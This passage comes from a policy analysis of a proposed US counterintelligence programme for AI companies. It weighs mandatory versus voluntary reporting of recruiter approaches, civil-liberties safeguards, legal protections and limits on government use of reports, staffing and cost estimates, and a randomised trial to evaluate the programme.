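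Dividing the work is probably the most practical arrangement. A small office with its own staff would take companies' calls and compare their reports, the FBI would investigate, and the NSA would supply intelligence. The Senate committee's joint strategy comes close to this, although the National Counterintelligence and Security Center would need more people at a time when its parent office is shrinking. Dividing the work partly answers the objection that agencies are overstretched, because routine calls would no longer take agents' time away from investigations, but there would still be a shortage of experienced people.

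### Whether companies should have to report

The argument for voluntary reporting is that companies talk more freely to someone who can't punish them. Feith wants the government to make the relationship valuable enough that founders choose to call. The argument for a duty to report is that many companies won't call voluntarily, especially when nothing has gone missing, so the government never learns that one recruiter has approached several of them.

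A duty to report might produce a manageable number of reports. If 500 AI companies reported as often as the average cleared facility did in fiscal year 2025, they would send about 850 reports a year, about 110 of which would describe real incidents. The more serious danger is that companies afraid of penalties would report anyone with foreign connections.

John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, told the June hearing on Chinese espionage that each time tensions with China rose without matching care for civil rights, Asian Americans were "treated as suspects in their own country", according to Legis1. One of his examples is the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ended in 2022. AI companies have a practical reason to share his concern, because they employ many foreign-born researchers who could take their skills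 elsewhere.

In reply, Feith says that security measures should be based on people's access, conduct and undisclosed affiliations, and should protect civil liberties. A programme could apply this with a reporting form that covers what the stranger did and wanted but not where the employee was born. Officials could treat an employee who reports an approach as a possible victim. An outside reviewer could check a sample of reports for bias and publish the results.

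These safeguards would not remove the problem. Foreign services do put pressure on people through relatives, so even a fair programme would probably warn researchers with family in China more often than others. Congress may also add rules that conflict with the safeguards by singling people out for where they come from rather than what they do. The House bill that would expand AI threat sharing would also deny intelligence funding to national laboratories unless they refused entry to foreign individuals from countries such as China, Russia and Iran.

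A sensible compromise would leave reporting voluntary for companies that receive only unclassified help. Companies that accepted classified warnings would have to report thefts and any approach they could connect to a foreign service, and would lose access to the warnings if they didn't. This follows Feith's principle that duties should come with access. There is also a case for requiring every frontier developer, including those outside the programme, to report a confirmed theft of model weights. Such a theft should be rare and easy to define, and much of the harm could fall on people outside the company.

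### Legal protection and the government's use of company data

A company that volunteers a report takes several legal risks. Under the Senate pilot, the public could not obtain the report through a records request, and the company would keep its trade secret protection and legal privileges. But the pilot would not protect the company from a defamation claim by someone it wrongly names.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers broader protection for technical information about hacking. It shields companies from some lawsuits, lets competitors exchange this information without breaking antitrust law, and limits how regulators may use it. Congress gave the act an expiry date, so companies should check whether it is still in force. The act was written for data such as malicious web addresses, so it often would not cover the name of a suspicious recruiter.

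Congress could extend similar protection to reports about people, but it would need to be more careful than with reports about web addresses, because a mistaken report could lead to someone losing their job. The law could protect a company that reports honestly and on reasonable grounds, while leaving it liable for a knowingly false accusation or for discrimination.

Companies also have reason to worry about what the government would do with their reports, which might contain employees' names, computer logs or details of unreleased models. The Senate bill strictly limits how companies may use intelligence from the NSA, but section 701 has no matching limit on how agencies may use information from companies. It requires the NSA to consult a civil liberties official and gives no new authority to collect intelligence on Americans, but neither provision would stop an agency from passing a company's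 admission of poor security to the officials who decide on its contracts.

A better law would allow agencies to use the reports only for counterintelligence and serious crimes, and require them to delete reports that produced no useful leads and to record who saw each report. It could also bar agencies from sharing the reports with contracting officials and regulators without the company's consent. But stricter rules will not reassure a company that expects officials to ignore them. A law would at least be harder to revoke than a memorandum, and Congress could let companies sue agencies that broke it.

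### What it would cost and who should pay

The Senate committee gave no estimate for its bill, because much of the intelligence budget is secret. A rough estimate is still possible for a programme that provides contacts, briefings and follow-up to 50 or 500 companies. It rests on these assumptions:

- The 50 companies are major targets, and each sends 40 reports a year. One contact officer looks after ten of them.
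- The larger programme adds 450 smaller companies, and each sends four reports a year. One officer looks after 30 of them.
- An analyst takes four hours to assess a report, compare it with others and reply, and so handles 400 a year.
- Every four officers or analysts need one manager, lawyer or other support worker.
- Each post costs $340,000 a year. That is what DCSA spent on industrial security in fiscal year 2025, divided by its 479 staff, according to GAO's figures.

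| | 50 companies | 500 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Contact officers | 5 | 20 |
| Reports a year | 2,000 | 3,800 |
| Analysts | 5 | 10 |
| Managers and support staff | 3 | 8 |
| Total staff | 13 | 38 |
| Cost a year | $4.4 million | $12.9 million |
| Cost per company | $88,000 | $26,000 |

The estimate assumes that each company files many more reports than the average cleared facility, because large AI companies have more staff and attract more attention than a typical small contractor. If every company sent twice as many reports, the larger programme would need 49 people and cost about $16.7 million. At DCSA's average of about $13,000 per facility, support for 500 companies would cost $6.5 million, but many cleared facilities get little attention at that level of spending.

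If Congress allowed it, checking job applicants against government records would add to the programme's cost. If the 50 major targets each submitted 200 names a year and each check took an hour, the programme would need about seven more people and $2.4 million. None of these figures includes FBI investigations, secure rooms, clearances for company staff or the cost of collecting intelligence.

Recruitment is a bigger obstacle than money. The larger programme would cost less than the upper estimate of what Anthropic pays the 33 counterintelligence staff it hired in 2026. But it would need slightly more than 33 people, most of them experienced officers willing to work for a government salary.

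Charging companies a fee would save taxpayers money and discourage frivolous applications, but even a modest fee could put off the start-ups that most need help. A fee might also conflict with another section of the Senate bill, which would prohibit paying for access to classified information. It would be simpler for the government to pay for contacts, warnings and follow-up, which companies can't buy elsewhere. Whether it should also pay for applicant checks is less clear, because the company gets most of the benefit and a large one could easily cover the cost.

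### Finding out whether it works

There is little public evidence that this kind of outreach prevents theft. DCSA counts reports and incidents, not the secrets protected. Supporters can reply that success is usually secret and the possible losses are enormous, but that argument would justify almost any cheap programme, even one that did not work. For example, if the theft of one company's most valuable secrets cost $1 billion, a $12.9 million programme would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of such a theft across all 500 companies by 1.3 percentage points.

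The Senate bill would require the NSA to evaluate its pilot continuously. At least 90 days before the pilot ended, the NSA would have to report to Congress on whether to extend, change or stop it. The bill sets no measures of success, and the NSA would judge its own work. Congress could improve the evaluation by choosing the measures in advance and asking GAO to check the results.

It could also test part of the programme with a randomised trial. If the office could not take on all 450 smaller companies in its first year, it could choose half by lottery. With the consent of all the companies, testers posing as recruiters could then approach employees in both groups. If staff reported the approach at 30 percent of the companies still waiting and at 50 percent of those already in the programme, the difference would be much too large to be due to chance. The office could also measure how long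 companies waited for a useful answer. Serious thefts are too rare for the trial to show how many the programme had prevented, but Congress would know whether companies had become better at noticing and reporting approaches.
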